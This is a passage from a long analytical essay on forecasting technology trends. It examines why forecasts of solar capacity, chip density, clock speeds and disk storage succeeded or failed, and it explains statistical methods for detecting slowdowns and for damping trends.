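The IEA answers that its outlooks contain scenarios, not forecasts. PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar* reports that Fatih Birol, the IEA's head, repeated this point when presenting a later edition with four scenarios. The argument has some merit, because the main scenario of the 2011 outlook assumed that governments would carry out the policies they had announced and no others. If they then introduced new subsidies, capacity additions could exceed the scenario without any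 mistake in the model.

But the defence is incomplete. Governments kept adding policies, so anyone using the scenario to plan a factory or a grid should have expected it to be too low. pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a review that found growth had far exceeded even the most progressive of the agency's scenarios. pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) quotes a critic's complaint that outsiders could not see how the model worked, which made it hard to tell whether a policy assumption or something else caused the low forecasts.

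Alexander finds the same pattern in United Nations projections of birth rates. In countries where the rate was falling, successive projections showed it levelling off soon, but it kept falling. He thinks it may recently have levelled off in South Korea but not in Colombia or Chile. A birth rate can't go below zero, so the decline has to end. But zero is too far below current rates to show when the decline will slow, so the projections needed independent evidence for a higher floor.

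### A logistic ceiling for wind and solar

In *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector*, Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes (2017) fitted logistic curves to the world's wind and solar capacity up to 2015 and concluded that the two together would level off at about 1.6 terawatts (TW, each 1,000 GW) around 2030. When they included industry forecasts for the next few years, the ceiling rose to 1.8 TW.

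The table compares their fitted ceilings with capacity at the end of 2025, as reported in the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable energy highlights 2026* (2026).

| | Capacity in 2015 | Fitted ceiling (95% range) | Capacity in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 229 GW | 314–397 GW | 2,397 GW |
| Wind | 433 GW | 640–832 GW | 1,291 GW |
| Both, fitted together | 662 GW | 1,218–1,633 GW | 3,688 GW |

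The total was already twice the most optimistic ceiling five years before growth was supposed to have stopped, and solar alone was six times the top of its range. The European forecast failed sooner. Hansen and colleagues had put the ceiling for European solar at 95–104 GW, but in *Outlook of solar energy in Europe based on economic growth characteristics*, Madsen and Hansen soon reported 110 GW installed, though they still saw signs of saturation.

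Growth in solar capacity did slow, from 75% in 2011 to 43% in 2012 and 29% in 2015. The logistic fit implied that capacity was approaching a ceiling, with the inflection point in 2013 or 2014. Instead, the growth rate levelled off, averaging 26% a year over the next decade. Rypdal (2018), in *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector*, compared the exponential and logistic curves with a power law, under which the growth rate keeps falling but capacity never reaches a ceiling. Once a power law is considered, the slowdown up to 2015 is much weaker evidence of a limit.

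Hansen and colleagues tested their approach by fitting logistic curves to nuclear power and European hydropower using only data from before 1985. The predicted ceilings were within 20% of the true ones. However, according to their own fits, nuclear power had passed its inflection point in the early 1980s and European hydropower in the late 1960s. Because growth in both was already slowing by 1985, the test gave little evidence of how well the approach would work for solar power in 2015.

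Hansen and colleagues also suggested four possible causes of saturation, one of which was a good one. Solar panels in a region all produce electricity at the same hours and, once built, at almost no extra cost, so adding more panels lowers the midday price of electricity. When the price in sunny hours no longer covers the cost of a new panel, investors stop building. Hansen and colleagues wrote that they could not tell from the data which mechanism was at work, and they estimated the ceiling from the curve.

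Forecasters could have estimated a separate ceiling from the midday price. When a region's solar capacity equals its average demand, panels in full sun can supply roughly all the electricity it uses. The noon output of any further panels is surplus unless batteries can store it or power lines can carry it elsewhere. In 2015 the world generated about 24,000 terawatt-hours of electricity, an average of 2.7 TW. Solar capacity would grow from 229 GW to 2.7 TW by late 2025 if it kept growing by 29% a year, as it did in 2015. If the true limit were half or twice as high, the date would move by less than three years.

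Hindsight makes that result look better than it should. A forecaster in 2015 could as reasonably have chosen one of the other three mechanisms, such as the rising cost of building on more remote land, and got a different date. World demand has also grown since then, and a global average doesn't show which regions fill up early. But the estimate is based on a stated cause, so others can check it, and it would have been far closer than the fitted curve.

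### Solar additions in 2025 and 2026

Solar additions set another record in 2025. pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025 says IRENA* (2026) gives 511 GW, up from the previous record of 452 GW. BloombergNEF counts 655 GW, and Kizhakedath (2026), in *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025*, reports 664 GW. Much of the gap probably arises because some counts use the panels' rated power and others use the smaller amount that their equipment can feed into the grid.

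After long underestimating solar installations, forecasters began to overestimate them. In early 2025, BloombergNEF expected 753 GW of installations in 2026, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026), but it then cut that forecast repeatedly. The table shows the later cuts, with the figures for China taken from Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026).

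| | World | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed in 2025 | 655 GW | 383 GW | 272 GW |
| Forecast for 2026, made in December 2025 | 649 GW | 341 GW | 308 GW |
| Made in October 2026 | 584 GW | 271 GW | 313 GW |
| Made on 30 November 2026 | 556 GW | 243 GW | 313 GW |

The latest figure would be 15% lower than in 2025, with all of the fall in China. If IRENA's count of additions also drops by 15%, total capacity will still grow by about 18% in 2026, after 27% in 2025. The relative growth rate would therefore slow, and 2025 may also be the inflection point.

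Analysts disagree about why solar installations are expected to fall in 2026. BloombergNEF, quoted by Joule Post, says major markets "are hitting saturation": grid operators are switching off panels at sunny hours, midday prices are low, and governments are slowing construction in response. The analytics firm GlobalData blames policy changes in a few large markets and denies that solar's fundamentals have weakened, according to pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026). Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) reports that GlobalData expects growth to resume from 2027.

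These explanations overlap more than they conflict. In June 2025 China stopped guaranteeing prices for new solar plants and made developers compete in auctions. DonanımHaber's *BloombergNEF, 2026'da güneş enerjisi kurulumlarının düşmesini bekliyor* (2026) reports that China added 212 GW in the first half of 2025 and only 72 GW in the first half of 2026. One reason for the drop is that many developers hurried to finish before the change. The effect of such a rush fades within a year or two. But the reform also hurts developers because midday power is cheap where solar is plentiful, and it will still be cheap in 2027 unless storage catches up. A recovery in Chinese additions without a large increase in storage would favour GlobalData's view.

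Longer forecasts now mostly show a plateau. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, reports the agency's estimate for 2026 to 2031, which averages about 600 GW a year, close to the 2025 level. The estimate comes from the IEA's annual renewables report, which the agency calls a forecast. The IEA is again predicting roughly flat additions, but this time it can cite falling prices and idle panels as evidence. DNV, a technical consultancy, expects additions to peak in 2026 and then hold steady for several years because of grid constraints in Europe and China, according to PV Tech's *DNV: Solar PV to become largest global contributor to electricity mix from 2031*.

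DNV expects solar capacity to double by 2030 and to reach 28 TW in 2060, more than ten times today's level, so it does not treat the plateau as a sign that capacity is nearing a final ceiling. A symmetric S-curve with its inflection point at the end of 2025 would level off at about 5 TW. The difference comes mainly from the fourth step of the limits method. DNV expects electricity demand to reach 2.5 times its 2025 level, and yearly storage additions have already grown 25-fold since 2020. Batteries move midday power into the evening, which raises the amount of solar capacity a grid can use.

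### Which limits held

Of these forecasts, only Hubbert's for American oil was both made in advance and roughly right. One success can't establish a rule, but it is useful to compare it with his world forecast, which used the same method in the same paper. By his figures, the United States had already used about a third of its crude oil, while the world had used only about 7% of its oil and gas. Geologists had surveyed most of the United States, but estimates for the Middle East were still changing sharply. The American peak was also at most 14 years away, too soon for new drilling methods to matter, while the world peak was more than 40 years away.

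The solar and birth-rate projections failed for a more basic reason. Forecasters predicted that the trends would soon level off without basing this on a measurement of how much solar power a grid could absorb or how few children people would choose to have. Hansen and colleagues did describe a mechanism that would limit growth, and their ceiling would have been better if they had calculated it from that mechanism.

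The firmest limits on growth are often too distant to help a forecaster, while nearer limits can change. The sunlight reaching the Earth is a firm limit, but solar power growing at its recent rate would take about 40 years to reach it. Low midday electricity prices can stop investors this year, but a government can change the market rules in months and a battery factory can open in two or three years. A forecaster who uses a ceiling that depends on prices, policy or current methods should therefore say how long it is likely to hold, as Hubbert did when he allowed 10 to 15 years before better oil recovery could change his date.

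## Successive technologies and the record of computer hardware

When one technique reaches its limit, the people who use it can switch to another, as aircraft designers did with engines. Computer hardware has a long record of such switches. Some forecasters announced the end of hardware trends that continued, while others extended trends that were about to stop.

### How S-curves can add up to exponential growth

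Suppose engineers improve a product with three techniques in turn. Each technique follows a logistic curve with k = 0.6 a year. Each ceiling is ten times as high as the previous one, and the inflection points are ten years apart. Buyers always choose the best version available.

| Year | Technique A (ceiling 10) | Technique B (ceiling 100) | Technique C (ceiling 1,000) | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
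| 5 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 15 | 10.0 | 50 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 95 | 47 | 95 |
| 25 | 10.0 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 100 | 953 | 953 |

The best available product improves tenfold every decade, or about 26% a year, although each technique behind it levels off. Growth is uneven, roughly fivefold in one five-year period and twofold in the next. If more techniques overlapped, these fast and slow periods would partly cancel out, and the line on a logarithmic chart would look straighter.

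By year 10, a forecaster could fit an S-curve to technique A and estimate its ceiling almost perfectly. Using that estimate as the ceiling for the product would be wrong by a factor of five in year 15 and 95 in year 30.

The exponential trend continues only if successors arrive on time and each one multiplies the result instead of adding a fixed amount to it. If B came ten years later, the best product would stay at about 10 from year 10 until year 21. If the ceilings were 10, 20 and 30, the product would roughly double in one decade and grow by only half in the next. Past successions don't guarantee that either condition will hold next time.

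The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) lists the successive technologies used to build computers, starting with mechanical relays in the 1940s, followed by vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and then integrated circuits, or chips, which put many transistors on one piece of silicon. The type of transistor used on chips also changed. Early designers used bipolar transistors, cheaper computers had moved to NMOS by the late 1970s, and most designers had switched to CMOS by the mid-1980s.

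CMOS circuits were slower than the ones they replaced, but they cut the power needed for a computation more than thirtyfold. The older circuits drew power all the time, while a CMOS circuit draws it mainly when its output changes. A forecaster who ranked the candidate technologies by switching speed would have rejected CMOS, even though it kept the trend going.

### Successors arrive irregularly

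In the example above, successors arrive at even intervals, which real ones rarely do. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, followed the best commercial product for each of 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, monitors, printers and computer storage. They describe performance as staying flat for a while and then jumping. By their estimates, incandescent bulbs improved by about 12% with each jump, with almost 20 years between jumps. Magnetic storage improved by about 42% every 15 months. Optical storage more than tripled with each jump, but the jumps were about 11 years apart.

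They then hid the last five years of each series, up to 2009, and compared several forecasting methods. These are the results for the versions that used only past performance.

| Forecast | Median error on a logarithmic scale | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| Logistic curve | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| No change at all | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| Steps and waits (their own model) | 0.20 | 1.2 |

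A forecaster who assumed no progress for five years would have beaten one who assumed exponential growth. This is evidence against extrapolating a single technology, but it is weaker than it looks because the test covers only one five-year period and includes some very old technologies, such as the incandescent bulb (1879).

The test also concerns individual technologies, while buyers care about the market as a whole. Liquid-crystal monitors first overtook cathode-ray tubes in 1996, lost the lead for a few years, and regained it permanently in 2001. Buyers benefited from whichever was ahead. A market can therefore keep improving even when most of its technologies are not. More competition doesn't necessarily speed up improvement, though. Sood and colleagues found that improvements were smaller and less frequent where more technologies competed.

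### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

The original Moore's law was Gordon Moore's forecast of the number of components on a chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) looked at the number that gave the lowest cost per component, which was then about 50 and had roughly doubled every year. He expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

Moore based his 1965 forecast on little evidence. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through five points from 1959 to 1964. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), he wrote that he had "just extrapolated this line" for another decade.

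But he had also checked whether anything would stop the trend within those ten years. With manufacturers' existing precision, 65,000 components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch, and the silicon wafers of the time were usually an inch or more across. He also argued that a flat chip has enough surface to shed its heat. He called growth over the longer term "a bit more uncertain". This local extrapolation, with a stated lead time and a check for nearby limits, worked. By 1975, the number of components had risen about 65,000-fold from a single transistor in 1959.

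Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, predicted a slowdown by splitting past growth into three sources and considering how long each could last, rather than by fitting a curve to the total.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Increase | Doublings | Moore's outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 | Continues |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 5.0 | Continues |
| Cleverer circuits and devices | About 100-fold | 6.6 | At most another fourfold |

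Moore used "cleverness" to mean mostly the removal of wasted space between components. The densest memory chip of 1975 had little wasted space left, so this source of growth was nearly exhausted. The other two sources had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore expected the number of components per chip to double about every two years by the end of the decade.

Growth slowed, but less than Moore expected. In the Semiconductor Digest interview *Moore's Law extended*, he said the number of components per chip had doubled every 18 months for a while and later came close to doubling every two years. Like Hubbert, he used a measured limit to predict that the trend would change. But Moore's limit applied to only one source of growth, so he forecast slower exponential growth rather than a ceiling.

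Moore's success can easily look greater than it was, because people later changed the law's definition. Mollick (2006) notes that Moore revised the law after ten years, despite its reputation as a "stable ruler" for companies. Sood and colleagues point out that two versions go by the same name, although doubling every 18 months gives a hundredfold gain in a decade and doubling every year gives a thousandfold gain. Moore remarked in 1995 that the term had come to cover almost anything in the industry that forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

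Moore's law may also have been partly self-fulfilling. Sood and colleagues cite Moore's view that chip companies invested heavily to reach the predicted performance before their competitors. A trend may last longer when an industry uses it as a schedule, so the record of chips may be a poor guide to other technologies.

### Predictions of the end of Moore's law

Many engineers have predicted when Moore's law would end. In 2005 Moore predicted that chips would reach a fundamental limit in another 10 to 20 years. In 2016 the last edition of the industry's joint roadmap projected that transistors would stop shrinking in 2021. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, considered the law dead, while Intel's head, Pat Gelsinger, disagreed, according to the encyclopedia article *Moore's law*.

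New techniques repeatedly postponed the end of the trend. Intel's Mark Bohr, quoted by Rambus, acknowledges that shrinking transistors is no longer enough on its own and lists the techniques that followed. Manufacturers strained the silicon crystal so that current flows through it more easily, replaced the insulating layer with a material that leaks less, and built transistors with gates on several sides. In slides from 2003, before the new insulator reached the market, Moore presented an experimental one that cut leakage to less than a hundredth of the standard material's.

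Transistor density is still rising, but in smaller steps. TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of chips, began volume production of its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. It advertises that this process fits about 15% more transistors in a given area than the one it introduced roughly two years earlier, whereas doubling every two years would require 100% more.

Cost per transistor, which was Moore's original concern, seems to have stalled earlier. It had been flat since the 28-nanometre generation of the early 2010s, according to figures that Milind Shah of Google presented at a 2023 engineering conference. The 2-nanometre process will lower it only if the price of a finished wafer rises by less than 15%, assuming that the same share of chips works. TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so outsiders can't check this directly.

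Yet the number of transistors per processor still follows the old trend. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 in 1971, and doubling that every two years gives 218 billion in 2024. Nvidia's B200, announced that year, has 208 billion. It combines two chips in one package, each about as large as the manufacturing equipment can print. Extending the trend therefore gives about the right number of transistors for the package, but about twice the actual number for a single chip.

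### Dennard's scaling rules

A processor's clock sets the pace at which it carries out instructions. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion ticks a second. Clock speeds rose for decades because smaller transistors switch faster. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974) showed that smaller, faster transistors need not make a chip hotter. They gave rules for shrinking a transistor by a factor κ, typically about 1.4 per generation of chips.

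1. Divide every dimension by κ, including the thickness of the insulating layer.
2. Divide the voltages by κ, and add κ times as many of the impurities that make silicon conduct. The electric fields inside the transistor then stay the same.
3. The current falls by κ, and so does the capacitance, the amount of charge that a circuit must move for each volt. Each circuit therefore switches κ times as fast.
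4. The power used by each circuit is voltage times current, so it falls by κ².
5. The area of each circuit also falls by κ², so the power per unit of area does not change.

With κ = 1.4, each generation fits about twice as many transistors into the same area and runs the clock about 40% faster, while producing the same heat. Dennard and colleagues tested the rules by making transistors in two sizes, with κ = 5. After they scaled the voltages and currents by five, the measurements for the two sizes matched closely. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that decades of growth in transistor counts depended on these rules, since chips would otherwise have produced more heat than anyone could remove.

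The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) gives the same result as a formula:

power per area = (circuits per area) × (capacitance) × (clock speed) × (voltage)²

Under Dennard's rules, these four factors change by κ², 1/κ, κ and 1/κ², which multiply to 1. If the voltage stops falling, the last factor stays at 1 and power per area rises by a factor of κ², so it doubles with every generation. Even if designers stop raising the clock speed, power per area rises by 40% per generation.

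### Why leakage ended the rules

The voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, but a little current flows below the threshold too. That current falls exponentially, typically tenfold for every 0.1 volts below the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.3 volts therefore lets ten times as much current through a transistor that is supposed to be off, and lowering it to 0.2 volts lets through a hundred times as much.

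Dennard's rules require a lower threshold in every generation, but the 0.1 volts stays the same because it depends on temperature. Dennard and colleagues acknowledged this in the 1974 paper. They noted that cooling the chip would help but would upset the rule for the current, and concluded that designers had to accept the exception. The exception mattered little while thresholds were high, because the leakage was tiny compared with the useful current.

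By about 2005, leakage was too large to ignore, and designers could no longer lower the voltage much. Horowitz (2014) reports that fast processors seemed to stay between 0.9 and 1.1 volts, and that the new three-dimensional transistors reduced this by 0.1 to 0.2 volts.

The rules also predict how much the change reduced gains in energy efficiency. When dimensions and voltage both fall by a factor of κ, the energy for one switching operation falls by a factor of κ³, or about 2.8 if κ is the square root of 2. When only the dimensions fall, the energy falls by a factor of κ, or about 1.4. An engineer quoted by insideHPC gives almost the same figures for the gain in performance per watt from each new generation, 2.8 times before the change and about 1.3 times after it.

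Heat had become a problem before the voltage stopped falling. The National Research Council explains that manufacturers kept supply voltages at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that designers raised clock speeds faster than transistors improved. Power consumption therefore climbed towards 130 watts, the practical limit for cooling a chip with air. By the time the voltage stopped falling, designers could no longer raise clock speeds much by accepting more heat.

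### The forecasts of 10 GHz chips

The chip industry did not foresee how suddenly clock speeds would stall. Its companies jointly published a roadmap, revised every two years, that set out what future chips would need. Design & Reuse reports that the 1999 edition forecast clock speeds of 4.15 GHz in 2005, close to the 3.8 GHz of Intel's fastest desktop processor that year. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) reports that the 2001 edition raised the figure for 2005 to 5.2 GHz and extended the forecast much further.

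| Year | Clock speed in the 2001 roadmap |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz |
| 2005 | 5.2 GHz |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz |

Desktop processors ran at about 4 GHz in 2016, a seventh of the forecast speed. By 2024 the fastest reached about 6 GHz in short bursts.

The roadmap's figures grow by 32% a year up to 2005 and by 17% a year after that, so it already included a slowdown rather than simply extending the trend. The slowdown it forecast was too mild, whereas the one the IEA forecast for solar power was too sharp. The roadmap also described its figures as targets and marked those for which there was no known solution. Later editions repeatedly cut the forecasts, and by 2013 the expected growth was down to 4% a year.

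A forecaster who started from the voltage could have done better. At κ = 1.4, the voltage takes nearly five generations to fall from 5 volts in the early 1990s to about 1 volt, or 10 to 14 years at two to three years per generation. Voltage scaling would therefore end in the early or middle 2000s. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because it uses the minimum voltage that designers later reached. A minimum of half a volt would have put the end four to six years later. But the reason for a minimum had been in print since 1974, and engineers could have estimated its level by measuring leakage.

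### Disk storage

Forecasters made a similar mistake with hard disks, which store data magnetically. Under Kryder's law, named after Mark Kryder, the chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, the density of data on disks doubles about every 13 months. Sood and colleagues found a doubling only every 28 months over the whole history of magnetic storage.

In 2009 Kryder and Chang Soo Kim published a more cautious projection. They assumed that density would grow by about 40% a year, so that by 2020 a small drive with two platters would hold more than 40 terabytes and cost about $40. In 2020, a drive of that kind held about 2 terabytes.

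The capacity of the large drives sold to data centres grew by only about 13% a year, from about half a terabyte per platter in 2009 to 2 terabytes in 2020. Weak demand for small drives therefore doesn't explain the miss, even though laptop makers were switching to solid-state memory. Extrapolating from a longer window would not have corrected the forecast either, because a doubling every 28 months would still have put the small drive at about 26 terabytes.

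Growth slowed because the successor technology arrived late. Each spot on a disk consists of magnetic grains, and if the grains are too small, ordinary warmth can flip them and erase the data. A more stable material solves that problem, but a normal recording head can't magnetise it. Engineers therefore developed a head with a tiny laser that heats the spot during writing. Seagate began selling such drives in large numbers only in 2024, and until then manufacturers had to rely on smaller gains from the old technique.

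An error band would have given some warning. For a quantity growing by 40% a year, Farmer and Lafond's results suggest a typical error (one standard deviation) of a factor of 4.6 after 11 years, if the forecaster has 20 years of past data and corrects for correlated shocks. The actual outcome lies just inside a band of two standard deviations, which is a factor of 21. The band is rough because it comes from cost data, but the single figure of 40 terabytes gave a false impression of precision. Kryder and Kim used that figure as the standard for judging whether newer kinds of memory could replace disks.

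Disks can be measured by speed as well as density. The Computer History Museum's *2015* notes that the speed of disk drives improved far more slowly than their other characteristics because it depends on moving parts. Users would therefore have seen much slower progress in loading times than in the amount of storage they could buy.

### Computing performance after clock speeds stalled

When clock speeds levelled off, chip makers put several processors, called cores, on each chip. The chip engineer Shekhar Borkar, quoted by Data Center Knowledge, says the extra cores kept performance growing.

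The power formula shows why several slower cores can do more work than one fast core using about the same power. Suppose a designer lowers the clock speed by 20%, which allows the voltage to be lowered by 20% too. Each core then needs 0.8 × 0.8², or about half, of the original power. Two such cores use about as much power as the original one and together do up to 60% more work. The second core needs extra transistors, but the number available on a chip was still growing.

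Total performance kept rising as a result. According to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?*, the computing capacity of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years from 1975 to 2009, a period that includes the first years after clock speeds stalled.

The TOP500 list of supercomputers covers a longer period. The fastest machine performed 60 billion calculations a second in June 1993, 281 trillion in November 2005 and 1.74 quintillion in November 2024. The record speed doubled about every 12 months until 2005 and about every 18 months after that. Growth slowed but did not come close to stopping, though part of it came from building larger and more expensive machines.

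A forecaster who in 2003 predicted that "computing performance" would keep growing exponentially was therefore right about supercomputers and wrong about clock speeds. For ordinary users, whether the forecast was right depends on their software. Several cores help only if a program can divide its work among them. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, the program can never run more than ten times as fast, however many cores it has. The National Research Council reports that single-processor performance grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years and then slowed substantially. Programs that could not be divided stopped getting exponentially faster at that point.

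The National Research Council also predicted in 2011 that chips with many cores would run into power limits within a few years. It considered processors designed for particular kinds of calculation a promising way forward. The leading supercomputers now get most of their speed from graphics processors, which are built to perform many similar calculations at once. Graphics processors do little to speed up a program whose steps depend on one another, so the supercomputers' total speed has kept growing partly because people have moved their work to problems that suit the new chips.

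## Noticing a slowdown and allowing for one in a forecast

The chip industry spent more than a decade cutting its clock-speed forecasts. It always takes some time to recognize a slowdown, because at first it looks like random scatter around the old trend. A forecaster can estimate how long that will take, and can also allow for a slowdown before seeing any sign of one.

### How long scatter can hide a slowdown

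Suppose a quantity has doubled every four months and then starts doubling every eight. On a logarithmic scale, the old trend rises by 0.25 doublings a month and the new one by 0.125, so the gap widens by 0.125 doublings a month. Suppose also that single measurements scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling, so a typical one is about 40% too high or 30% too low. After eight months, the gap is one doubling, or two standard deviations.

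Two standard deviations is a common threshold because, if errors are normally distributed, only 2.3% of points fall that far below an unchanged trend. After eight months, a new point still has only a 50% chance of crossing the threshold, because its own error may push it up or down. The chance reaches 90% after about 13 months.

Averaging several measurements makes a slowdown detectable sooner because their errors partly cancel. After six monthly measurements, the new points lie an average of 0.44 doublings below the old trend. The standard error of that average is 0.5/√6, or 0.20 doublings, so the shortfall is more than two standard errors. The table shows how long the expected shortfall takes to reach two standard errors for slowdowns of different sizes.

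| Doubling time after the slowdown | Using one new point | Using the average of monthly points |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stops | 4 months | 4 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 5 months | 20 months | 12 months |

Measuring more often helps only modestly. Taking four measurements a month would reduce the six months in the second row to four months, but only if the measurement errors are independent.

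The calculation so far assumes that the forecaster knows the old trend exactly. If they estimated it from 12 monthly measurements with the same scatter, the slope has a standard error of 0.04 doublings a month, which adds more uncertainty to the forecast with each month they extend the line. A single new measurement would then not be expected to fall two standard errors below the trend until more than 17 months after the slowdown begins, instead of eight. With two years of earlier data, the wait is just under ten months.

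The wait is far longer if the scatter comes from lasting shocks, as in the random-walk model used for local extrapolation. Monthly shocks of half a doubling would accumulate, and the gap would take 64 months to reach two standard deviations. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a low point is a bad measurement or a real setback, but can't tell from the point alone.

### Repeated checks and change-point tests

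Someone who checks one new point against an unchanged trend has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm. Over 12 monthly checks, the chance of at least one rises to 24%. A forecaster who follows 20 such trends for a year should expect false alarms in about five of them. False alarms may be even more common in published work if people write about a trend only when it seems to be slowing.

Monthly checks do catch real slowdowns sooner. In the example with a known trend, there is a 64% chance of an alarm within six months, because scatter pushes some points below the threshold early. But to limit false alarms to 5% a year, the forecaster has to raise the threshold to about 2.6 standard deviations, which the gap reaches only after ten and a half months.

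Statisticians use *change-point tests* to look for a lasting change in a series. In one version, for past data, the forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithms, then fits two joined lines, trying the bend at each possible date, and keeps the date that reduces the errors most. Searching many dates makes it easy to find a bend that is only noise, so the improvement must be larger to count as evidence than if the forecaster had named the date in advance. An outside event can supply such a date, as China's solar pricing reform did in June 2025.

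Another version, the cumulative sum or CUSUM test, runs as new data arrive.

1. Measure how far each new point lies below the old trend, in standard deviations.
2. Subtract an allowance, commonly 0.5, for ordinary scatter.
3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it would become negative.
4. Raise the alarm when the total passes a chosen threshold, such as 4.

If the trend hasn't changed, this test gives a false alarm about once in 28 years of monthly data, compared with about once in four years for the single-point rule at two standard deviations. Fewer false alarms often mean a later warning, however. In the example, the expected shortfalls bring the total past 4 in the eighth month.

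All these rates depend on the errors being normally distributed. Sandberg and colleagues warn that forecasts can fail badly when extreme errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts. They cite a calculation in which an average settles after 30 observations from a normal distribution but needs 100 billion from a Pareto distribution. They also point out that businesses and governments can't wait for the five standard deviations that some sciences require. In the example, a single point would take 20 months to reach that threshold.

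### What kind of slowdown it is

Once growth has slowed, a chart of the relative growth rate against the level, with no time axis, can help show what is happening.

| Pattern as the level rises | Growth it fits |
|---|---|
| Growth rate stays flat | Exponential |
| Growth rate falls in a straight line | Logistic, with the ceiling where the line reaches zero |
| Growth rate stays flat, then falls | A limit that takes effect suddenly |
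| Growth rate drops to a lower flat line | Slower exponential growth |

Plotting the growth rate against the level y is a direct way to estimate the damping function H(y), which is the growth rate divided by its starting value k. For example, if growth is 45% a year at a level of 10 and 40% at a level of 20, a straight line through the two points reaches zero growth at a level of 100.

Noise makes the chart hard to read. With the scatter of half a doubling used above, a growth rate calculated from two points a month apart has an error of 0.71 doublings a month, several times the true rate of 0.25 or 0.125. Measuring growth over a whole year cuts the error to 0.06 doublings a month but leaves only one independent growth rate per year. Sandberg and colleagues add that errors of a fixed absolute size are more likely to distort the ratio than errors of a fixed percentage.

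Measurement errors can also make growth look damped when it isn't. On a chart of growth against starting level, a measurement that is too high makes the level look high and the growth that follows look low, which tilts the trend downwards. Plotting growth against the average of the logarithms at the start and end of each period removes most of this bias.

### Reacting before the evidence is clear

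A forecaster can react to an unexpectedly low data point without deciding that the trend has changed. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, describe a correction that adds the latest error to the next forecast. This moves the forecast towards the new level if the series has shifted, but adds noise if it hasn't.

They therefore used a cautious version that averages recent errors, caps the result at two standard deviations and applies half of it. One-step-ahead forecasts improved substantially for quarterly, daily and hourly data and slightly for yearly data. For monthly and weekly data, the gains and losses were similar. The correction shifts the starting level, but the forecaster still has to decide how much growth to expect from there.

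### Damped trends

A *damped trend* reduces the forecast growth by a fixed factor in each period. The forecast h periods ahead is

S + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)·T

where S is the current level, T is the current trend per period, and φ is a number between 0 and 1. Both S and T are smoothed averages that give more weight to recent data. With φ = 1, the forecast is a straight line. With φ = 0.9, growth is 90% of T in the first period, 81% in the second and 73% in the third. Total growth approaches φ/(1 − φ) times T, which is nine times T.

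When S and T are logarithms, the percentage growth rate shrinks each period and the forecast follows a Gompertz curve, which levels off toward a ceiling. Choosing φ therefore sets the ceiling, even if the forecaster never states it. A quantity that has been doubling every year would double nine more times with φ = 0.9, approaching 512 times today's level, and 19 more times with φ = 0.95.

In *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, Gardner and McKenzie (1985) tested damping on 1,001 series, mostly business and economic data, from an earlier forecasting competition. They hid the last 6 to 18 observations of each series and used the rest to choose φ. The table compares the average percentage errors of the damped forecasts with those of an undamped linear trend.

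| Periods ahead | Damped trend | Linear trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% |
| All lead times | 16.2% | 18.1% |

The yearly series end at six periods, which may be why the errors are smaller at 12. The median errors were much closer, at 8.4% and 8.8%, so damping helped mainly by preventing some very large errors.

Damping made almost no difference for series with strong trends. In a subset of 111 series, the fitting procedure damped only about 20% of the yearly series, most of which rose or fell steadily. It damped more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series, whose trends were more erratic. Gardner and McKenzie also describe a rival system that damped every trend. It had the lowest median errors in the original competition, but some of its errors were extremely large. These results are weak evidence for heavily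 damping the trend of a technology that has improved steadily for decades.

Later competitions mostly support some caution about extending trends. In M3, which had 3,003 series, the Theta method beat the damped trend, but Castle and colleagues explain that Theta also reduces the past trend, by half. They list damping growth rates among the principles supported by M4's 100,000 series. *The M4 Competition* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods combined several forecasts.

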